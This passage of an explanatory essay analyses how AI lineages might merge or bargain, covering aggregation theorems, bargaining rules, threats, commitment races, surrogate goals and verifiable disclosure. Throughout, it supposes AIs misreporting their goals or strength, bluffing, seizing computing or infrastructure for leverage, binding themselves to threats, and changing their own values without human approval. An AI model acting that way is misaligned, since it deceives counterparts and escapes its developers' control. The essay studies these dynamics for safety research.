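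No weights make the successor prefer to give both parents a chance, because the expected utility of a gamble is an average of its possible results, and an average can't be higher than the best of them. With weights of 8/17 for paperclips and 9/17 for staples, the two plans tie. If the staple weight is higher, the successor tries only for staples, and if it's lower, only for paperclips. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. He suspected that standard decision theory, which describes how individuals decide, isn't adequate for an agent that has to represent a group.

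But the AIs can get what they want from a rational successor if they toss the coin before they build it. If it lands heads, they build an AI that wants only paperclips. If it lands tails, they build one that wants only staples. Before the toss, this gives the paperclip AI a 45% chance of success and the staple AI 40%. Critch's framework includes such lotteries, since his machine can draw a random number before it acts and stick to the plan that the number selects. More generally, the parties could bargain over the odds and let a random draw fix the weights.

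The timing of the coin toss affects who has a reason to abandon the plan. If the successor already exists with the tied weights and hasn't yet tossed the coin, any news that raises the chance of meeting the paperclip target from 90% to 91% gives it a reason to skip the toss and make paperclips. If the parents toss the coin themselves, the loser has a reason to back out before the successor takes over.

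Economists had met a similar puzzle long before. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967), a comment on Harsanyi's paper, considers a planner with a benefit that only one of two people can have. The planner can give it to the first person or toss a coin for it. If the two people count equally, the sum of expected utilities is the same either way, so Harsanyi's planner is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. He therefore rejected the premise that the planner must rank gambles by their expected utility.

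Defenders of Harsanyi reply that our sense of fairness is a poor guide here. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that serves many people. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want if it knew more. The post argues that intuitions about how to distribute good things don't carry over to distributing utility, and that we should give up the wish to add a term for equality if it conflicts with the axioms.

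That reply doesn't apply to Dai's example. The staple AI could refuse to sign even if it cares nothing about fairness, because it would get nothing from signing. But Diamond wanted a planner who prefers the coin toss, whereas Dai's AIs only need the toss to happen, and they can arrange that themselves. The example is therefore good evidence that a sum with fixed weights isn't enough, but weaker evidence that the successor has to be irrational.

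### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem has another problem when the parties assign different probabilities to the same events. Dai gave the example of two AIs that can try to open an alien safe the next day, paying $1 for each combination they try. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because they started with different beliefs.

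If they don't merge, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from a guess. That is more than 2, so both try. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, it gives each combination a probability of 0.45. A guess is then worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so the merged AI doesn't try to open the safe. Both parents can predict this, so they refuse to merge.

Here the successor acts on a belief that neither parent holds. Both parents would prefer a successor that spent a dollar on each guess and credited the contents to whichever parent turned out to be right, since each values that plan at 2.7. But they can't both have a 90% chance of being right, and someone who knew nothing about the safe except what the two AIs believe might reasonably think the averaged AI was the only sensible one of the three.

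Critch worked out a general rule for a successor whose parents disagree about the facts and want a plan that is Pareto optimal according to their own beliefs. The successor must use each parent's beliefs to judge how well an action serves that parent. It must also update each parent's weight over time, multiplying it by the probability that parent had assigned to what the successor then observed.

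Suppose two lineages start with equal weights, and the successor observes something that lineage A had given a probability of 0.8 and lineage B 0.4. A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. After ten such observations, A's weight is 1,024 times B's, and the successor has almost stopped pursuing B's goals.

Accurate predictions earn a party more influence over goals, which *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains as the settling of bets. Two people might bet $100 on the year Michael Jackson was born, even if nothing else they do depends on the answer. The answer then matters because the loser has to pay.

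In their main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split gives each a utility of 20. They could instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each would then expect a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

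No fixed weights can produce that plan. A robot with fixed weights gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is at least 2/3, and splits the cake if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. The cake's colour doesn't change her weight, so it doesn't affect the robot's choice. If the weights instead start equal and change with the cake's colour, a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so giving Alice the whole cake scores best.

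The proof uses an imaginary machine that believes a coin toss has already put it in one of two worlds. In one world Alice's beliefs are true and the right thing to do is to maximize her utility, while in the other the same is true of Bob. The bargaining weights are the odds of the coin. The machine's best plan is then the Pareto optimal plan for the real Alice and Bob. As evidence comes in, the machine updates the odds in the ordinary way, towards the world in which that evidence was more likely. Critch remarks that a mind that worked like this might feel as if it were discovering the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

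If the cake is equally likely to be red or green, this plan gives Alice and Bob each a 50% chance of getting all of it, which is worth 15 on average. Both would do better by splitting it for 20. Economists use the term *spurious unanimity* for cases like this, where the parties agree on a plan only because each is sure that the other is wrong. Such a plan can still be Pareto optimal in Critch's sense, because his definition uses each party's own beliefs to measure that party's prospects. Overconfident lineages could therefore agree to merge on terms that a neutral observer would expect to hurt both.

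Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped changing their minds. In reality, a party that hears a confident disagreement might suspect that the other side knows something it doesn't. Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in return for information, and he warns that parties may gain by misreporting their beliefs. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent with shifting weights and examined its behavior in a simple environment. Their work helps to show how such an agent operates, but it does not solve the problem of honest reporting.

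### Do relatives escape the problem?

If the parties share the same beliefs, they give the same probability to everything that happens, so the weights never change and the successor can maximize Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. Two lineages with a common ancestor started out with the same beliefs, but that may not be enough to keep the weights fixed.

Sharing evidence might be enough to settle factual disagreements between ideal reasoners. Suppose the medical lineage thinks the next dangerous virus is 80% likely to come from bats, and the ecology lineage puts it at 40%. If they disagree only because one has read hospital records and the other has read field surveys, they should reach the same estimate after sharing what they have read, and would then have no reason to bet against each other. They would still need a reason to share honestly, though, because withholding evidence at the right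 time could gain a lineage some bargaining weight.

Real lineages also differ in ways that sharing records wouldn't fix, because fine-tuning on one subject can change how a model handles unrelated ones. The medical lineage might interpret the same survey of bats differently for no reason it could find in the data. If the developer has kept a copy of the ancestor, the lineages could give it both sets of records and let the successor start from the ancestor's estimates, which neither side's later training would have influenced. But the ancestor would lack the expertise gained from that training, so the lineages might reasonably trust it less than they trust themselves.

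Dai has a different reply to Critch's result. He suggests that if AIs merge, they will use decision procedures that survive merging, so that two AIs that follow such a procedure can merge into a third that follows it too. Writers on decision theory already look for procedures that an AI would keep if it could rewrite itself, and Dai's suggestion applies the same requirement to mergers. He suspects that *updateless decision theory* may already meet it. An agent that follows this theory chooses a complete plan based on its starting beliefs and then carries it out, instead of deciding again whenever it learns something.

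Critch's own proof makes this fairly plausible. The best plan for Alice and Bob, judged from the start, maximizes a sum with fixed weights. The weights appear to change only when someone describes the plan one step at a time. An updateless successor would look at the whole plan, so it could settle the bet over the cake without changing its goal. Dai sets aside uncertainty about things an AI could work out from what it already knows but hasn't yet, such as the result of a long calculation. Two lineages with the same starting beliefs and the same data could still disagree about such things.

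He is also predicting which AIs will exist, and his prediction depends on merging being useful enough that AIs or their designers choose procedures that allow it. If human developers trained one lineage for hospitals and another for conservation, the two may not have such a procedure when they first need one.

### When one side is more patient

The parties may also disagree about how much the future matters. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), by the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, shows that if the members of a group discount the future at different rates, the group will be inconsistent over time under any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous wishes and doesn't just follow one member.

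Suppose the medical lineage values a benefit 50% less for each year it is delayed, and the ecology lineage values it 10% less. They merge with equal weights, and the successor can finish either 100 studies now or 138 in a year. Both lineages value the studies equally. The successor averages 0.5 and 0.9, so it values a study finished in a year 0.7 times as much as one finished now. Waiting is worth 138 × 0.7 = 96.6, so it chooses the 100 now.

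Suppose the same choice is a year further off, so the successor must choose between 100 studies next year and 138 the year after. A delay of two years multiplies value by 0.25 for the medical lineage and 0.81 for the ecology lineage, an average of 0.53. The 100 studies are worth 100 × 0.7 = 70 today and the 138 are worth 138 × 0.53 = 73.1, so the successor plans to wait. But if it applies the same formula again next year, it faces the original choice and takes the 100. Neither parent would change its plan this way, because the medical lineage would always take the 100 and the ecology lineage would always wait.

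The successor can avoid contradicting itself if it keeps to the plan it made on the day of the merger, but the weights then shift towards the more patient parent. After one year the medical lineage's share of the weight falls from half to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.45), or about 36%. After ten years it is under 0.3%. The medical lineage could accept those terms because it hardly cared about year ten at the merger, though the hospitals that trained it might care much more.

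## How much weight would each lineage's goals get?

The lineages need a common utility scale before they can set bargaining weights, because doubling all of one lineage's utilities has the same effect on the weighted sum as doubling its weight.

One option is *range normalization*, in which each party scores its best outcome 1 and its worst 0. Another is *variance normalization*, in which the parties rescale their utilities so that both are equally spread out over the possible outcomes.

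Suppose next year's research could have ten different results. The medical lineage wants only one of them, a vaccine, while the ecology lineage wants any of five others equally. Each lineage scores the results it wants at 1 and the rest at 0, so range normalization changes nothing. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.3 for the medical lineage's scores and 0.5 for the ecology lineage's. Dividing each lineage's scores by its standard deviation makes the spreads equal, so a result it wants now scores 1/0.3 = 3.33 for the medical lineage and 1/0.5 = 2 for the ecology lineage. The joint successor gives these scores equal weight and has to choose between a plan with a 70% chance of the vaccine (and otherwise a result that neither lineage wants) and a plan that is certain to produce a result the ecology lineage wants.

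| Scale | Vaccine plan | Ecology plan |
|---|---|---|
| Range normalization | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 1 |
| Variance normalization | 0.7 × 3.33 = 2.33 | 2 |

The successor follows the ecology plan under one scale and the vaccine plan under the other. Both scales look neutral, so each lineage could sincerely argue for the one that favors it.

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, a paper about agents too far apart to communicate, Oesterheld objects to range normalization because it favours parties that are easy to please. Range normalization also doesn't work for an AI that always wants more paperclips, since that AI has no best outcome. Oesterheld is more hopeful about variance normalization and cites a proof by Owen Cotton-Barratt that, under certain assumptions, it is the only scale that gives every party the same voting power. But the variance depends on which outcomes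 the parties list. Adding ten outcomes that neither lineage wants raises the weight of a medical success from 1.67 times that of an ecological one to about twice.

Either scale can also produce a compromise that one party would refuse. In Oesterheld's example, a millionaire and a beggar agree to give their goals equal weight, so the millionaire spends half her money on the beggar's wishes and gets little back. He suggests setting the weights so that everybody gains equally from the compromise. To do that, the parties need to know what each would get without a deal, which economists call the *disagreement point*.

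### Dividing the gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that starts from the disagreement point and needs no common scale for the parties' utilities. Each party's gain is its utility from the deal minus its utility from no deal, and the parties choose the deal for which the product of their gains is largest. Multiplying one party's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the parties still choose the same deal. Ray and Vohra (2024) also start from this product and extend the rule to cases where groups of parties can threaten to leave.

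Suppose that without a deal, the clip AI and the tack AI would split both ores 60–40 and make 180 clips and 120 tacks. On the relevant part of the outer edge, each extra clip means 2 fewer tacks.

- 200 clips and 200 tacks: gains of 20 and 80, product 1,600
- 210 clips and 180 tacks: gains of 30 and 60, product 1,800
- 220 clips and 160 tacks: gains of 40 and 40, product 1,600

Nash's rule selects 210 clips and 180 tacks. This result determines the bargaining weights, which are inversely proportional to the gains under this rule. Gains of 30 clips and 60 tacks give weights of 2/3 for clips and 1/3 for tacks. These weights are the same as for the deal with 220 clips, so the successor would still need a tie-breaker.

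Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. Each party works out the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than it would be with no deal. The parties then choose the best deal that gives both the same fraction of their maximum gain. The clip AI could gain at most 60 clips and the tack AI at most 90 tacks. The best such deal gives each AI four-sevenths of its maximum gain, so they make about 214 clips and 171 tacks.

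The argument for this second rule is that, under Nash's, a party can end up with less when its prospects improve. Suppose the medical and ecology lineages would both get 0 without a deal. With a deal, they can give 10 to either one and nothing to the other, or follow a joint plan worth 7.5 to each. Nash's rule selects the joint plan. Then a new tool makes possible a plan worth 10 to medicine and 7 to ecology. The product of their gains rises from 56.25 to 70, so the lineages switch to the new plan and ecology drops to 7, even though ecology could now have more than before at every level of benefit to medicine above zero. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the lineages would use a lottery between the new plan and giving ecology everything, which is worth about 7.7 to each.

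Nash's defenders can answer that outcomes nobody would choose shouldn't affect the deal. In the ore example, the tack AI's share under the later rule depends partly on the 210 tacks it could make if the clip AI gained nothing, which the clip AI would never willingly accept. There is no obvious way to settle this argument, and two intelligent agents could disagree about it.

### What the power to do harm is worth

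In the earlier example of a fight over a pool of computing time, lineage A expected 0.5 of the pool from a war and lineage B expected 0.3. If the lineages would go to war without a deal, both rules split the remaining 0.2 evenly and give A 0.6 and B 0.4.

Now suppose A develops a weapon that would leave B with only 0.1 after a war, while A would still get 0.5. Splitting the remaining 0.4 equally gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, so A gains a tenth of the pool without using the weapon.

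In this example, A's share is (1 + A's war payoff − B's war payoff)/2. Every extra 0.1 of harm that A could do to B therefore raises A's share by 0.05. A even benefits from a weapon that would hurt both sides, as long as it would hurt B more. If using the weapon would reduce A's war payoff to 0.4 and B's to 0.1, A's share would rise from 0.6 to 0.65. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a sequel to Diffractor's posts on bargaining, traces the problem to solutions in which each side's fallback strategy is to maximize its own utility minus the other's.

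Partly shared goals give related lineages only limited protection from such a threat. Suppose each values the other's use of a resource at 0.2 of its own, and A finds a weapon that can destroy 0.2 of what B would have had. Nash's rule still gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, because the overlap in their goals changes both sides' gains in the same way. But the overlap gives B more reason to doubt that A would use the weapon, since A would lose 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 by its own values.

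### What counts as strength among copies?

The disagreement point between two countries depends mostly on armies and money. Two lineages of copies might instead compare their number of copies, the computing power they use, the infrastructure they control, or their age.

If weights are set by counting running copies, a lineage can gain weight by starting more of them, though the rule looks fair because it resembles one person, one vote. Suppose lineage A has 600 copies and lineage B has 400. The day before the count, A starts another 900. It now has 1,500 of the 1,900 copies, and its weight has risen from 60% to 79% without any change in what anybody wants. B can do the same. If both multiply their original numbers by ten, the weights return to 60–40, but the data centre is running 9,000 extra copies just for the count.

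The mathematics also provides little reason to count copies. Oesterheld points out that when two parties have the same utility function, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the compromise. Only the total weight on that function matters, so 600 copies that want the same state of the world are equivalent to one party with their combined weight.

He does see a reason to give common goals more weight. If an agent's goal is already part of the compromise because somebody else holds it, the agent may gain nothing by joining. He therefore suggests making each value system's gains proportional to the resources it brings in. For the lineages, that would mean counting computing power, which is harder to inflate because a lineage can't copy a chip. But a lineage could still seize machines before the merger is negotiated, and the developer could quickly move machines from one lineage to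 the other.

Controlling infrastructure gives a lineage bargaining power out of proportion to its size. Fifty copies that run the cooling system could stop the other 950 from working. They would bring few resources to a merger but could do great harm without one, so Nash's rule would give them a large share. As in the example of A's weapon, this gives every lineage a reason to seek control of infrastructure.

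Goals could be weighted by each lineage's age, which no lineage can increase before the talks. But two lineages with a common ancestor are equally old unless age is measured from some later event. If that event is the last major retraining, the lineage that has gone longest without one gets the most weight.

The lineages could avoid some of these problems by basing the weights on a past date, much as companies count the votes of whoever held shares on a certain day. They could also use weights that their common ancestor chose before the split, when it didn't know which lineage would be stronger and had no reason to favour either. Oesterheld discusses a similar argument for equal weights, which goes back to Harsanyi and is based on what people would agree to if they didn't know whose position they would occupy. But if A now expects 0.7 from a war, it has no reason to accept 0.5 under its ancestor's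 weights unless something binds it to them.

### Arming before a deal

If the power to do harm pays, each lineage has a reason to get more of it before the talks start. Suppose either can spend 0.03 of the pool on a way to sabotage the other, which would lower the other's war payoff by 0.2. If they then bargain by Nash's rule, they end up with these amounts after paying for the sabotage tools:

| | B doesn't arm | B arms |
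|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't arm** | A 0.60, B 0.40 | A 0.50, B 0.47 |
| **A arms** | A 0.67, B 0.30 | A 0.57, B 0.37 |

Each lineage does better by arming, whatever the other does, but if both arm they both end up with less than if neither had.

Very capable AIs might foresee all this, bargain as though both had already armed, and save the 0.06. This requires each to know what the other could build. A lineage with a secret weapon gets a larger share only if it proves that the weapon exists, and the proof might show the other side how to defend against it. The other side could promise a larger share in advance if an agreed check confirms the weapon. That helps if the promise will hold after the check, but even mentioning that there is something to check reveals part of the secret.

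Two lineages could still fight even if they knew each other's goals perfectly. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studies a party that claims some resources and another that sees the claim only imperfectly and must accept or contest it. They sometimes end up in conflict despite knowing each other's goals, and conflict is more likely when the second party sees the claim less clearly. In the data centre, the medical lineage might take more machines than its share while the ecology lineage notices only that its own jobs are running slowly.

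When the situation repeats, the responder can deter large claims if both parties see the same evidence of what the claimant did. If only the responder sees it, deterrence may be impossible. A shared record of who used which machine might therefore help the two lineages more than their common ancestry, which gives them information about each other's goals but not about each other's recent machine use.

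### Commitment races

Seeing clearly what the other side has done can also leave a lineage open to threats. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat, however unfair, if resisting would be worse, and it makes threats when it expects them to work.

Suppose A irrevocably binds itself to reject anything below 0.69 of the pool. B expects only 0.3 from a war, so if it learns of A's commitment, it will do better to accept the remaining 0.31. If B had bound itself first, it could have demanded 0.49, and A would have accepted 0.51 because it expects 0.5 from a war. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns of any commitment by the other. If both do, their demands add up to 1.18 of the pool, and they fight. This is like the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each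 other and one can win by throwing its steering wheel out of the window, but they crash if both do so.

An agent counts as first if the other learns of its commitment while still free to adjust to it, regardless of which committed earlier in time. An agent that thinks for longer might find a better commitment, but it might also work out what the other will do and end up giving in. The race therefore pushes agents to commit while they still know very little.

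Even reasonable-sounding commitments can conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's solution, while the other considers it bullying to demand more than Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war. In the ore example, the clip AI might insist on the 214 clips it gets from Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, and the tack AI on the 180 tacks it gets from Nash's. Making 180 tacks leaves only enough ore for 210 clips, so they would be fighting over 4 clips.

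*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even a superintelligence could be bound by reckless commitments, because it might have made them early, before it was wise enough to see the danger. People rarely carry out ruinous threats, but AIs might, because they could bind themselves for life by editing their own code, and some may be much harder to retaliate against. These arguments mostly show that the problem could happen, and Kokotajlo isn't certain that it is a big one.

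*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligence could escape a commitment race by refusing to simulate the other party until it had made its own commitment. The author found a potentially fatal flaw within days. The post now claims only that its method can prevent a disaster when two sides' demands overlap slightly. That would still be useful for AIs whose demands overlap by, say, 4 paperclips.

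### Rules that don't reward threats

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has suggested a way to bargain with someone whose idea of fairness differs slightly from one's own. Suppose B thinks a 50–50 split is fair and A demands 60–40. B accepts with a probability just under 5/6. A then expects slightly less than 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, so it gains nothing by demanding more, but the two still make a deal most of the time.

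This discourages A only if A knows B's policy before choosing its demand. If A has already committed to asking for 60% because it assumed B would always give in, the deal fails about one time in six, and both are worse off.

Diffractor has also proposed a division, the *ROSE value* (short for random-order surplus extraction), that is meant to remove the reward for building weapons. A hypothetical coin toss decides which party moves first. The first mover assumes that the other will do what is best for itself, gives it just enough to do what is best for the two of them together instead, and keeps the rest. Each party's share is the average of what it would get under the two possible orders.

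Suppose that when A moves first, B could get 0.3 on its own, while the two together could get 1. A gives B 0.3 and keeps 0.7. When B moves first, A could get 0.5 on its own, so each gets 0.5. A's average over the two cases is 0.6, the same as under Nash's rule without the weapon. If A moves first and threatens to destroy 0.2 of whatever B gets, B could get only 0.1 on its own, but the two together could get only 0.8. A still keeps 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The weapon no longer raises A's share, so A has no reason to build it.

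Diffractor calls the result threat-resistant rather than threat-proof. It handles threats that simply destroy some of the other side's utility, but some conditional threats may still work. A bargaining problem can also have several ROSE solutions, and the parties then have to bargain over which one to use. Diffractor tentatively suggests applying the method again to that dispute, in the hope that each round leaves less to argue about.

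A commenter on the proposal raised a further difficulty, using the example of a baker who has made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. Because he loses nothing by handing it over, the rule sets the price at one cent, even though the ingredients cost a dollar. To recover that dollar, he would have to agree on a price before baking. A lineage that develops something valuable before the talks would be in the same position, because a rule that gives no weight to threats to withhold something also leaves out the resources used to make it.

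### Making failure cheaper

A *safe Pareto improvement*, a term Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in a 2022 paper, is a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. It doesn't require them to agree on a fair division. The agents keep making the same demands, but a failure to agree does less damage.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives simulated conflict as one example. Two parties, A and B, bargain as they would have anyway, but if the talks fail they simulate a war and honour the result. A would win a real war with probability 0.6, so A expects 0.6 of the pool from the simulation and B expects 0.4. A real war would destroy part of the pool, so they would expect only 0.5 and 0.3 from it.

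The other main example is a *surrogate goal*, something an agent makes its successor care about so that threats will be aimed at it. The ecology lineage might build a successor that minds losing a useless file of random numbers slightly more than losing its habitat models. An extortionist will then do better by threatening the file, and if they carry out the threat, the models survive. The successor has to give in to threats against the file about as readily as it would have given in to threats against the models. If it gave in less readily, the extortionist would go back to threatening the models, and if more readily, it would be easier to exploit. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld had the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

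The most obvious danger is that parties will demand more once failure does less harm, just as insured drivers may take more risks. DiGiovanni discusses the partial safeguard of joining only if the other side would have made the same demands had you stayed out. Even with this safeguard, a lineage might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart joins, when it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't join. Researchers disagree about whether a good safeguard must also prevent this.

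The parties could also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which brings back the bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which each agent would want to join and would end up no worse off than if it had fully given in to the others. Those results rest on strong assumptions, namely that the agents commit independently and can verify how each would have behaved in other circumstances. An improvement may also be hard to find. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives efficient methods for some versions of deciding whether one exists, but shows that other versions are NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

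An agent probably also has to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. A developer could accidentally prevent this. In DiGiovanni's example, a company forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval, so the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal if no human survived to approve it. A companion guide by DiGiovanni (2026), *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes planned tests for whether AI systems recommend ruling out such options. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that outside experts at a workshop that February stressed the need for such tests and for more work on the basic concepts.

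### Is it harder to agree or to enforce?

Writers on LessWrong have disagreed about whether AIs would find it harder to bargain over a merger or to enforce it. Some think bargaining would be harder, because people have tried many times to find a fair way of choosing among Pareto optimal outcomes, and nobody has drawn a clear line between bargaining and extortion. Enforcement looks easier to them because AIs might inspect each other's code or hand everything to a joint successor.

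Others think enforcement is the bigger obstacle, at least for people. The staff of a large company could all benefit from a deal to stop shirking and fighting over territory, but nobody could enforce it. Universities reward academics for publishing papers, partly because an agreement to reward work on the most important problems would be much harder to enforce.

A lottery that replaces a war needs enforcement too. Suppose country A would beat country B with probability 0.9, and a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A win on nine of the sides. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway and would probably win. B would then have to win both the roll and the war to survive, a chance of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, compared with 10% in an ordinary war. B has no reason to agree to the roll unless something can make A accept the result.

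These examples are good evidence that people often fail at enforcement, but weaker evidence about AIs that could bind themselves. For such AIs the two problems are connected, because whatever would let A bind itself to accept the die would also let it bind itself to demand 0.69 of the pool. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, where neither can check what the other has done until later. Both might do it, and the harder their locks are to undo, the worse their position is when they find out.

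Some commitments avoid this trap by depending on what the other side commits to, such as a promise to cooperate only with an AI that has made the same promise. Another proposal is a compulsory waiting period in which each party can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. The two AIs that had both demanded 60% could then back down, although each might wait for the other to do so first.

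## Can one lineage find out what another really wants?

Most of these bargaining methods assume that the lineages know a good deal about each other. Each needs to know what the other wants, how much it would give up to get it, and how strong it is, since strength determines what both would get without a deal. If one lineage hands over a program for inspection, the other also needs to know that this program really runs the first lineage's machines. Otherwise the inspection reveals nothing about that lineage's goals or strength.

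### Why honest reports are hard to get

A lineage has little reason to lie about what it wants. If a paperclip AI claims to want staples, it gets a joint successor that makes staples. It can gain more by lying about how strongly it wants paperclips.

Suppose the clip AI in the earlier example secretly values a tack at 0.6 of a clip. That is enough for it to turn its ore 2 into tacks even if it gets nothing in return. But if the tack AI believes the clip AI cares only about clips, the clip AI can demand ore 1 in exchange. Related lineages may have a lot of sympathy for each other's goals that they could hide in this way.

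A lineage can also gain by bluffing about its strength. In the earlier dispute over a pool of computing time, lineage A had a 0.6 chance of winning a war in which each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the pool. Splitting equally what they saved by not fighting gave A 0.6 of the pool. If A convinces lineage B that its chance of winning is 0.8, the same rule gives it 0.8 of the pool. B can foresee this and discounts what A says, so A has trouble convincing B even when its chance really is 0.8.

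Better negotiating procedures can't fully solve this problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved, as mentioned earlier, that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade when the buyer and seller don't know each other's values. They assumed that each party knows only the range and probabilities of the other's value, that the two ranges overlap, and that either party can refuse to take part if it expects to lose. Only a subsidy from an outsider could guarantee the trades, because the rewards needed to keep both parties honest would exceed what the trade is worth.

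Suppose the medical lineage has a block of computing time that it values at 0.4, and the ecology lineage values the block at 0.6. Each knows only that the other's value is somewhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. They name prices at the same moment, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, both misstate their values:

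- The seller asks for two-thirds of its value plus 1/4, which is about 0.52.
- The buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus 1/12, which is about 0.48.

The two lineages don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited both. With these strategies, they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and no other procedure does better on average. They miss about 44% of the trades that would help both, but those are the trades with the least to gain, so they lose only about 16% of the possible benefit. A subsidy could make the missing trades happen, but it would have to be at least 1/6 per attempt, which equals the lineages' average total gain from perfect trading.

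The theorem has exceptions that may help related lineages. If the ranges of values the two parties might place on a good don't overlap, a fixed price between the ranges can suit both. Suppose the lineages know from their shared history that the medical lineage values the block at between 0.2 and 0.4 and the ecology lineage values it at between 0.6 and 0.8. They can trade at 0.5 without learning anything more. The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of payment is always worth the same to each party. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is possible if the parties dislike risk enough, or if their private information makes little difference to their utility. Lineages with diminishing returns dislike risk, and lineages that separated recently may have little private information that matters. The theorem is therefore probably a bigger obstacle for two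 paperclip-style maximizers from different makers than for lineages like these.

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, used the same method to study war, where either side can walk away from a deal at any time. They found that whether the sides can be sure of avoiding war depends on what they are uncertain about. If both know that A would win with probability 0.6, but neither knows how much the other would suffer in a war, they can give A 0.6 of the pool and B the rest. Each side then does better than by fighting, however much it would suffer in a war. If they are instead uncertain about A's chance of winning, and the harm from war is small enough, every procedure with voluntary agreements leaves some chance of war.

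### Proving strength without losing it

To see why uncertainty about strength is worse, suppose A is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.9 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. Only A knows which. War again costs each side 0.1. A strong A expects 0.8 from a war and rejects anything less. But B expects 0.3 from a war on average, so it won't give 0.8 to every A that claims to be strong. B does best by offering slightly more than 0.2, which only a weak A accepts, so they fight if A is strong.

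A strong A could prevent this war by proving its strength, but as with the secret weapon, the proof might remove its advantage. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which inspectors who come to assess a country's army also learn where its weak point is. In the data centre, A might have one poorly protected backup in one of two places. If B attacks the right place, B gains 0.1 and A loses 0.3. If B attacks the wrong place, B loses 0.2. B won't guess, because its expected payoff from guessing is (0.5 × 0.1) − (0.5 × 0.2) = −0.05. But if A allows an inspection, B will offer 0.8 and then attack the backup, leaving A with 0.5. A strong A therefore refuses the inspection, and the war happens even though A could have proved its strength.

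DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side instead submit a program that examines the other side's program, then decides what to reveal and what to do. A's program would reveal A's strength and weak point only if B's program committed B to making the agreed offer and leaving the backup alone. Otherwise it would reveal nothing, and A would punish B.

They prove that with such programs, the parties can reach in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others punished it and kept their secrets. This includes the outcomes that waste nothing. The result avoids Myerson and Satterthwaite's obstacle because the disclosures are verifiable, so nobody needs a reward for honesty. It doesn't determine which of the good outcomes the parties will choose, so they still have to bargain.

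If each program has to simulate the other before acting, neither may ever finish. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an earlier idea of Oesterheld's to solve this. Each program simulates the other, but with a small probability it discloses and cooperates without completing the usual checks, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. This makes the programs slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1%, the expected gain from cheating is at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff.

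The proposal still requires proof that the program a lineage shows is the one in control. Showing the program is also risky, because a lineage's full code may reveal the secrets that its program is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AIs could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report only the actions and disclosures that each side's program had selected. If a copy tried to send out anything the other side had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

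This suits AIs better than countries because an AI can send a copy of itself to be deleted afterwards. But both lineages would have to trust the box. Checking it should be easier than checking two huge neural networks, though if it ran in a data centre, the owner of the machines could presumably interfere with it. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their scheme as an ideal standard and say that neither human institutions nor AI systems have the necessary abilities yet.

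### Where are a neural network's goals?

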